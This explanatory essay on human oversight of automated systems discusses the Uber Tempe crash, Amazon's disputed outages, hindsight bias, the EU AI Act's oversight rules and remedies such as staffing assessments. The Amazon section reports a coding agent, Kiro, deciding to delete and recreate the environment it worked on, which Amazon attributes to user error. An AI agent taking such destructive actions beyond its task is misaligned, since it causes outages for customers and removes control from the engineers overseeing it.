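Both accounts were based on facts. Operators did depart from the procedure, and managers had let the procedure, the instruments and the training deteriorate. But the two accounts lead to different remedies, because retraining the crew would not have repaired the level indicator.

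### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. An automated driving system controlled the car, and one operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

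| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a cyclist |
| 1.2 | The system determined that a collision was imminent and relied on the operator to respond |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
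| 0.02 | She began to steer left |

The operator had clear instructions to oversee the system, watch the road and take over in an emergency. She had a working brake and steering wheel, and the road was dry and lit. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But the car was travelling at 39 mph, about 17 metres a second, when it hit Herzberg, and by the time the operator looked up she had almost no chance of stopping the car in time.

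Investigators found that the design of Uber's system "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019). When a crash had become unavoidable, the system did not brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking to switch off whenever its own system was driving.

The company used to put two operators in each car. It installed a tablet that made monitoring simpler and then removed the second operator. The NTSB found that this change increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a safeguard. Managers could have used recordings from a camera in the car to check whether operators watched the road, but they rarely did.

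In March 2019 prosecutors announced that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year they charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

#### Was the operator a moral crumple zone?

The case for calling her a moral crumple zone is that she was the only one to face criminal charges, although Uber had set the conditions she worked under. Uber decided that one person would monitor the system alone, that the car's factory-fitted automatic braking would be off, and that its own system would leave some emergencies to the operator. It could also have expected her attention to lapse. The NTSB describes her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, and experiments have repeatedly found that people miss failures when they monitor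 automated systems.

On the other side, Elish's term describes a person with little control, and this operator had the means and probably the time to prevent the death. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, drug or alcohol impairment, and inexperience with the system. Her phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. She chose to do that, whereas Bainbridge was concerned about people who try to pay attention and lose concentration. The system had also been driving for only 19 minutes, less than the half hour Bainbridge gave as the limit on attention.

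The case for blaming her conduct during those seconds is persuasive, but it doesn't explain why the consequences were so uneven, since Uber had far more influence over how often operators would become distracted and what would happen when they did. Prosecutors have to prove a crime, which is harder than showing that a company contributed to a crash. Even so, the operator faced criminal charges over a risk that her employer had increased.

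Footage of other operators could help separate her failure from Uber's. If investigators reviewed 100 uneventful trips and found an operator watching a phone on two of them, her behaviour would look exceptional. If they found it on 60, almost any replacement might have done the same, and most of the responsibility would shift to the managers who had not checked on their operators.

### The outages at Amazon

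The Amazon dispute covers two sets of incidents, one at its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the other at its online shop.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI tools had contributed to at least two AWS outages. In one, in December 2025, engineers let a coding agent called Kiro make changes, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The interruption lasted 13 hours. According to Gizmodo, the other incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

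Amazon replied that the December interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions. It attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false".

In early March, Amazon's shopping site had several outages within a week. One lasted about six hours and kept customers from checking out or seeing prices. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report about a document prepared for an internal meeting on the outages. An early version listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

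Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It also said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its original claims.

| Disputed point | Press reports | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the December interruption | Changes made by Kiro | Wrongly set access controls |
| AWS incidents involving AI tools | At least two | The second never happened |
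| AI's part in the shop's outages | One factor in a longer pattern of incidents | AI tools involved in one recent incident, no AI-written code |
| New approval rule for AI-assisted changes | Senior engineers must sign off | No such rule |

#### What Amazon's explanation leaves open

Amazon says that in the one March incident that involved AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. In the same statement, it says that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had allowed a user's error to have too broad an effect. These claims are compatible only if "cause" means the missing safeguard, because the advice was also one of the steps that led to the outage.

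Whether the engineer made an avoidable mistake depends on what the tool showed him. If it named the wiki page and its date, he could have checked whether the advice was current. If it gave only a confident answer, he may have had no particular reason to doubt it. Amazon's statement does not specify which it did, so it is impossible to judge how much control he actually had.

Amazon described both the December interruption and the March incident as user error, which might suggest a moral crumple zone, but it also acknowledged weak safeguards and changed its own practices. After the December interruption, for example, it began requiring peer review for access to live systems. It did not name the engineers or mention any punishment in its statements. The customers who couldn't place orders clearly bore some of the consequences.

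#### What Amazon had changed before the outages

Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* says that Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro, one of the company's AI tools, and tracked its adoption closely. Like the output target at the company that He and colleagues studied, this goal did not define how much checking was enough.

Amazon also cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter that often criticises the company, argued that mandatory peer review depends on the kind of people Amazon had been laying off. The tension is real, but Roytburg reports that most of the October cuts affected middle managers, and there is no public evidence that the teams behind the outages had lost reviewers.

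#### The disputed sign-off rule

The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for Amazon's shop technology, wrote in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers needed more senior engineers to approve any AI-assisted change. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, repeats this report and includes Amazon's denial that it required such approval.

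NDTV, citing Business Insider, later reported a different measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before releasing them. The reset covered every change to those systems, whether or not the engineer had used AI, so Amazon could have introduced it and still have been right to deny the sign-off rule. Without Treadwell's full note, outsiders cannot tell whether the Financial Times misread it, the company changed its mind or its denial was too broad.

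If the rule did exist, it would make a senior engineer accountable for more work without necessarily giving them more control. Suppose six colleagues each submit ten AI-assisted changes a week, and each change takes twenty minutes to review. The senior engineer would need twenty hours a week to review them all. If they had only five hours, they could spend just five minutes on each change but would still have to sign every one.

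The rule might not have prevented the March incident either. The engineer was following an AI tool's advice, and it is unclear whether that would count as an AI-assisted change. Even if it did, a senior engineer would have caught the mistake only by knowing, or finding out, that the wiki was outdated.

### What investigations show well and badly

A good investigation can establish a sequence of events that nobody fully understood at the time. At Texas City, investigators reviewed more than 30,000 documents, held 370 interviews and tested the instruments. In Tempe, investigators used video and vehicle data to compare the operator's gaze with the system's classifications almost second by second. Both investigations also uncovered decisions made long before the accident that an observer in the control room or the car could not have seen.

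Nobody outside Amazon has done comparable work on its outages. The company reviews incidents through an internal process called Correction of Error, but its public statements are only a few paragraphs long. They give Amazon's account of what went wrong and leave out most of the evidence a reader would need to check it.

Even a thorough accident investigation provides little evidence of how often supervisors prevent accidents. If operators at one plant safely handled five of ten dangerous situations, and operators at another safely handled 995 of 1,000, each plant would have five accidents. The accident reports could look identical, even though the operators' success rates would be 50% and 99.5%.

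The same problem affects statistics about human error. The NTSB testified to the US Senate that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018 and that most of these deaths could be linked directly to human error. These figures leave out the crashes that drivers avoided, so we can't tell from them whether replacing drivers with automation and a supervisor would save lives.

A count of AI-related outages can mislead in a similar way. If nine in ten of a company's changes are labelled as AI, as at the company in that study, and those changes are as risky as the others, about nine in ten outages caused by code changes will follow an AI-labelled change. To learn whether AI makes outages more likely, Amazon would need to compare the failure rates of similar changes made with and without it.

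Investigators can partly solve this problem by also studying ordinary operations. The Texas City investigators examined five years of earlier startups and found that most had produced high liquid levels in the tower. There had also been eight serious releases of flammable material from the vent stack in the years before the explosion. The danger was therefore familiar and usually passed without a disaster, but these findings don't establish how often an operator had prevented one and how often the refinery had been lucky.

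### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning its outcome. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to judge how likely different outcomes of an unfamiliar historical event had been. People he had told the actual outcome rated it as more likely than others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

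The operator at Texas City was looking at a reading of 7.9 feet when the true level was 158 feet and the tower was nearly full. People who read about the accident know the true level and may wonder why nobody stopped the pumps, but a fair judgement of the operator has to start from the 7.9-foot reading.

Some conduct looks wrong even without hindsight. The operator of an Uber self-driving car could understand that she should watch the road without knowing that a pedestrian would appear. She had that duty because nobody could predict when she would have to intervene.

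Hindsight can also distort judgements about managers. After an accident, investigators search years of documents for warnings, and at a large company they will nearly always find some. An independent panel found significant process safety problems at all five of BP's American refineries, but only Texas City had an explosion on this scale in March 2005. The problems made a disaster more likely, but they didn't make it possible to predict when or where it would happen.

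Documents written before an accident provide some protection against this bias. At Texas City, one of the key risks identified for 2005 was "Texas City kills someone". Because this was written before the explosion, it is much better evidence that the risk was foreseeable than a manager's recollection afterwards.

### Learning and blame

The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia warned that investigators often stop once they have found the part that broke and the person most closely connected with it. The organisation then repairs the part, retrains or replaces the person and believes it has solved the problem. The Texas City investigators quoted this warning and extended their inquiry to BP's executives in London and the federal regulator.

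The NTSB does not assign fault, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil lawsuits for damages. But its reports can still influence whom people blame. The NTSB's statement of probable cause for the Tempe crash began with the operator's failure to monitor the road and listed Uber's decisions as contributing factors. An equally accurate account could have begun with Uber's weak oversight.

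One practical reason to limit blame is that frightened people hide problems. Some workers at Texas City feared retaliation if they reported safety concerns, and the refinery failed to learn from earlier incidents. Johnsen and Park argue that an investigation should start with "human error", because the useful question is why the action made sense to the person at the time.

Lessons from one accident can change practice at other sites. After the Texas City accident, federal investigators recommended protecting people in temporary trailers at refineries. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board later noted that another refinery, in Superior, Wisconsin, began requiring blast-resistant trailers for contractors during major maintenance in 2013, five years before its own explosion.

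Learning from Herzberg's death without blaming anyone would not settle what her family was owed or whether anyone deserved punishment. A company could also use talk of learning to protect the executives who had cut its staff.

European aviation law tries to combine learning with accountability through a "just culture". The definition, which Johnsen and Park quote, protects front-line staff from punishment for actions that match their training and experience, but not for gross negligence or deliberate violations. The law does not apply to refineries, test cars or online shops, but its distinction helps compare the cases. The Texas City board operator would have considerable protection, because the level reading was false and departures from the procedure had become normal. The Uber operator would have a much weaker claim, since she was streaming a show while her main task was to watch the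 road. For the Amazon engineer, the decision would depend on whether he could reasonably have discovered that the advice came from an outdated wiki.

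## Rules and remedies, and how well they have been tested

The supervisors at Texas City and in Tempe were able to intervene, but the first lacked the right information and the second wasn't watching. The European Union's AI Act has rules meant to prevent both problems, but only in AI systems it classes as high-risk.

### What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable overseers to:

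- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though uses such as policing and border control may be exempt.

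The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must keep system logs for at least six months and suspend any system they have reason to think presents a risk. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a covered system in the workplace. But deployers may organise their own resources, and neither article limits how many systems one person may oversee or sets a minimum time for each decision.

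These rules cover much of what Sterz and colleagues say an effective overseer needs. A working stop button gives the overseer causal power, and understanding the system gives them epistemic access. The Act is vaguer about whether overseers must have enough time and attention, which depends mainly on how companies and regulators interpret "necessary support".

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment published in July 2026 postponed them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

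| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, says that Annex III systems in use before December 2027 will be exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly or a public authority uses them. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. It is therefore too early to know whether the Act improves oversight.

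#### Whether the Act covers the operator and the engineer

The plant's optimiser may fall outside these rules. Under the amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation is not a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is. The optimiser is meant to save energy, but a bad setting could overheat the column. Its classification might depend on whether a separate safety system would shut the column down before it overheated.

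Even as a safety component, the optimiser would be high-risk only in certain settings, such as a regulated product that needs an independent safety assessment, or critical infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald lists critical infrastructure as digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list does not include chemical plants. A coding agent that edits billing software does not obviously fit any of the Act's high-risk uses.

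Both employers do have a duty to support their staff's AI literacy, because that duty covers all AI systems. The amendment weakened the duty, which previously required companies to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. They no longer have to guarantee any particular level for any individual.

### The overseer as the last barrier

In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (2025), Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen of the Norwegian energy company Equinor criticise approaches to AI risk that rely too heavily on the operator as the "ultimate barrier". They argue that such approaches assume human oversight is possible without establishing that it is.

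In the oil and gas industry, a safety barrier is a measure that prevents an accident or limits the harm. It can include equipment, such as an automatic shutdown system, and operators' tasks. Companies must define these barriers for each site, and technical barriers should be as independent of other systems as practicable. If this standard applied to people, the plant operator would be a poor barrier against a faulty sensor that fed both her screen and the optimiser, even if her reject button worked.

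*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) identifies related problems with the Article 14 duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias. A provider might treat displaying a warning as enough, although research suggests that instructions do not prevent the bias. The duty falls on the provider, but the deployer controls many of the causes, including workload and training. The rule might also encourage providers to make overseers too suspicious, for example by having the system express doubt about good advice. The deployer would then face the consequences when its staff overturned correct decisions.

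Laux and Ruschemeier also reply to the criticism. They argue that a warning that changes nothing should not be enough, because Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee a system "effectively". They think Article 26 can plausibly be read as requiring deployers to address automation bias too, as far as they control its causes. On that reading, a company using the system could break the law by giving an overseer too little time, even if the provider had supplied a good stop button.

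Enforcing this would be hard because one bad approval rarely proves automation bias. The overseer might have made the same mistake without the AI system. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could look for patterns in the time stamps of decisions. The optimiser makes 72 proposals in a twelve-hour shift. If the log showed that the operator had approved each one within three seconds, an expert could reasonably conclude that she wasn't checking them.

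The reply only partly answers the criticism. It shows that the Act does not leave everything to the overseer, but neither article requires a company to introduce a fault and measure whether the overseer catches it in time. A provider and a deployer could both document their measures carefully without learning whether the operator could stop the column from overheating.

### Testing a reorganised team before the change

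Hazardous industries come closer to such a test with a procedure called management of change, which means assessing a proposed change for new risks before making it. Companies first used it mainly for equipment, but losing an experienced operator can be as dangerous as removing an alarm. Johnsen and Park include management of change in their account of meaningful human control.

The UK's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, applied the idea to staffing and management in *Organisational change and major accident hazards* (2003). Under the guidance, companies should plan a reorganisation, assess its risks, and monitor the results. To assess the risks, a company maps each safety-related task from the person who does it now to the person who will do it afterwards. It also checks whether the new team could cope with realistic accident scenarios.

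The consultants Philip Brabazon and Helen Conlin developed a method for the second check, and the regulator published the method in 2001. Operators, managers and specialists choose several scenarios and answer yes-or-no questions about whether the team could detect the problem, diagnose it and return the plant to a safe state in time. The questions include whether someone is always watching the process, whether phone calls or paperwork could distract that person, and whether helpers could arrive soon enough.

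Another part of the method uses "ladders", which describe better and worse practice in areas such as training, fatigue, and roles and responsibilities. Assessors decide which rung describes their plant and whether it is high enough to be acceptable. In 2004 the Energy Institute, a professional body, published a guide that extended the method to automated plants. The method can show that a team is too small or badly supported, but it doesn't calculate an ideal number of staff.

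#### One night at the distillation column

Suppose the company wants one operator to supervise three columns that now have one operator each. The assessors imagine that a temperature sensor in one column starts to read too low one night. The optimiser proposes more heat, the operator approves it, and the pressure starts to rise. Eighteen minutes later, a relief valve will open and release flammable vapour. The times below are invented and are given in minutes.

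| Step | One operator per column | One operator for three columns | One operator for three columns, with new equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the rising pressure | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Diagnose the faulty sensor | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Switch to manual and cut the heat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait for the pressure to stop rising | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **13** | **21** | **11** |
| **Time left before the valve opens** | **5** | **None (3 minutes late)** | **7** |

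In the reorganised team, the operator notices the rising pressure later because she is busy with another column. Diagnosis takes longer because the colleague who reads the thermometer on the column itself now also covers another unit. The plan fails the test, even though the operator has the same skills, authority and reject button as before. The new equipment is an alarm for rising pressure and a second thermometer that she can read on her screen.

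The company could also tell operators to cut the heat whenever the pressure rises unexpectedly and look for the cause afterwards. The reorganised team would then need 7 + 1 + 4 = 12 minutes, without any new equipment. This rule would make the operator's priorities clearer and give her more actual control, because she could act before finishing the diagnosis. The company would have to accept some unnecessary interruptions to production.

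The assessors would then make the scenario harder. The operator might be on a break when the pressure starts to rise, or two columns might set off alarms at once. The assessors would also ask whether she had controlled a column by hand recently, and whether she would be willing to cut production at night without calling a manager.

The method's main weakness is that it relies on the assessors' judgement, and a team that wants the reorganisation to go ahead may be optimistic. The company could check the estimates by feeding a false reading into a simulator during an ordinary shift and timing the response. No published study seems to have compared accident rates at plants that did and did not use the method, so it is best understood as a careful way to find weaknesses, not a proven way to prevent accidents.

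### Five remedies compared

Staffing assessments can show that a supervisor lacks control, but the company still has to decide what to change. No strong evidence from workplaces where people supervise AI supports any of the five remedies below.

| Remedy | Where researchers have tested it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner who can stop the system | In a factory, but only the authority to deal with faults | Unnecessary stops, and blame concentrated on one person |
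| A limit on systems or changes per supervisor | In simulations; workplace evidence is indirect | More staff or less output |
| Practice without the tool | In a laboratory, over short periods | Time, and some risk if people practise on the live system |
| Worker participation in design | In factories, but for output and staff turnover | Slower projects and time away from normal work |
| Job crafting | Not at all for AI; training has been tried in other jobs | Tasks that nobody does, and loss of skill |

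#### A named owner with authority to stop the system

Naming an owner should save time in an emergency, because everyone knows who decides and that person doesn't need permission. The best workplace evidence is Toby Wall's study of manufacturing machines, in which performance and well-being were better when operators could deal with problems themselves. But Wall and his colleagues tested the effect of giving operators authority to handle faults, not the effect of naming one person as accountable.

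The evidence that accountability reduces errors comes only from the laboratory. In Linda Skitka's experiment, people made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy, but a similar experiment with professional pilots found no significant effect.

The owner must also be free to stop the system even if nothing turns out to be wrong. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs the plant £20,000 and a missed fault costs £2 million. Stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above 1%. If the chance were just over 1% at every stop, about 99 in 100 stops would look like mistakes afterwards. A manager who demanded an explanation for each one would soon teach the owner to wait, even though she would still have the formal authority to stop the system.

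Naming one person as responsible for an AI tool's work can expose them to more blame without giving them more control, as Amazon's disputed sign-off rule might have done. That person therefore needs enough time to check the work and a working stop button.

#### A limit on systems or changes per supervisor

Limiting the number of systems one person supervises protects the time and attention they need for each. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested this in a simulation, published in 2007, in which 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles and redirected them in flight. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles. They proposed that performance was likely to deteriorate once people were busy more than about 70% of the time.

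The number 16 would not apply at the chemical plant, but the measure of busy time might be useful there. If each column kept the operator busy for 25% of a shift in which nothing went wrong, three columns would keep her busy for 75% of it.

The evidence for limiting how much code is reviewed at once comes from a workplace but is indirect. In 2006 Jason Cohen of SmartBear, a company that sold code-review software, published an analysis of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco. Reviewers found fewer faults per line in larger changes, and he recommended reviewing no more than 400 lines at a time. Larger changes may have contained fewer faults per line, so the finding does not prove that a limit would help.

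The effect of a limit also depends on what it counts. If the insurance company limited the engineer to approving ten changes a day, his agent could bundle more work into each one. A limit on lines changed would be harder to evade, but a short change to a tax rule can need more thought than a long change to a help page. With either limit, the company would have to hire more reviewers or accept fewer changes.

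#### Practice without the tool

Regular manual work should maintain the skills and knowledge that fade when people only watch. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator if that was impossible.

In a flight simulation study published in 1996, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy gave some participants ten minutes of manual control over an otherwise automated monitoring task partway through the experiment. When the automation resumed, these participants caught significantly more of its failures than those who had no manual period. The whole experiment lasted only about an hour and a half, so the benefit may have come from renewed attention more than from skill.

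A study of colonoscopies by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) suggests that doing some work without the tool may not be enough to maintain skill. Doctors at four Polish centres began using AI to help find growths called adenomas, but continued to do some examinations without it. In examinations without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the tool was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. Doctors may have lost some skill, but the researchers compared different patients at different times, so other changes could have contributed to the fall.

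The engineer could practice by writing one billing change a week himself, which would take him a few hours and carry little risk. Practicing manual control on a live column could waste energy or spoil a batch. A simulator would be safer, but the company would have to buy one and keep it up to date.

#### Worker participation in design

Workers often know things that a designer does not, such as which sensor sticks in cold weather or which alarm everyone ignores. If workers help to design the tool and the job around it, the company can learn these things before installation. According to Niehaus and colleagues, European employers' organisations and trade unions have agreed that humans should keep control over machines and AI at work. But neither this general commitment nor the AI Act's duty to inform workers gives operators a say in the design of a screen.

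In the classic workplace experiment, published in 1948, Lester Coch and John French studied workers whose jobs were being changed at an American pyjama factory. Those who helped to plan the change soon regained their old output and then exceeded it. In the group that had no say, output stayed low and 17% left within forty days. The groups were small. French and other colleagues ran a similar experiment at a Norwegian shoe factory, published in 1960, and participation did not increase production there.

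Neither experiment measured whether workers became better at catching a machine's faults. A more relevant hint comes from the university security centre, where analysts used the Companion far more after its builders added screenshots that let them check its work. This increase in use does not show that the analysts oversaw it better.

Participation takes operators away from their shifts and may delay a project. It also works badly if the company asks for advice after signing the contract, because operators then spend time on a design that nobody can change.

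#### Job crafting

Workers may redesign their own jobs without waiting for management, which researchers call job crafting. Afiouni and Pinsonneault argue in *Ripples of Change* that people do this to regain a sense of control when an AI system arrives. The changes spread in four "ripples", as workers change first their tasks, then their skills, then their relationships at work, and finally their idea of what the job is.

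How people handle a task they share with AI depends on whether they trust the AI with it, and on whether they try to change the work or adjust themselves to it.

| | Tries to change the work | Adjusts to the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusts the AI** | Augment: combines the AI's abilities with their own | Delegate: leaves part of the task to the AI |
| **Distrusts the AI** | Duplicate: repeats the AI's work independently | Withdraw: keeps away from the task |

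An operator who trusted the optimiser might use its forecasts to plan the whole night's production, or let it choose the settings. If she distrusted it, she might calculate every setting herself or pass the approvals to a colleague. She could switch between these responses as her trust changed. Afiouni and Pinsonneault warn that people who delegate or withdraw may lose the skills they no longer use.

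The model's goal is a state that Afiouni and Pinsonneault call "human-in-control", which they define as a person's perception that they can deliver the outcomes they want at work. Because this is perceived control, an operator who stopped checking the optimiser and came to see herself mainly as a trainer of new staff might feel fully in control of her job but be unable to take over the column.

Afiouni and Pinsonneault leave testing the model to later research. Job-crafting training has been tried in workplaces in other settings, and a 2019 meta-analysis by Bogdan Oprea and colleagues found that it increased people's engagement with their work. Engagement does not measure whether someone can catch a fault. Managers could support useful crafting by explaining what they want from AI, since frequent users in Makridis's surveys were slightly more engaged where the strategy was clear.

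Job crafting seems to take little management effort because workers redesign their own jobs, but their choices can conflict. If the day operator and the night operator each decided that reading the independent pressure gauge was now the other's job, both might be happier with their work, but nobody would read the gauge. The company would need to review these informal changes from time to time, using the same task map it would draw up for a planned reorganisation.
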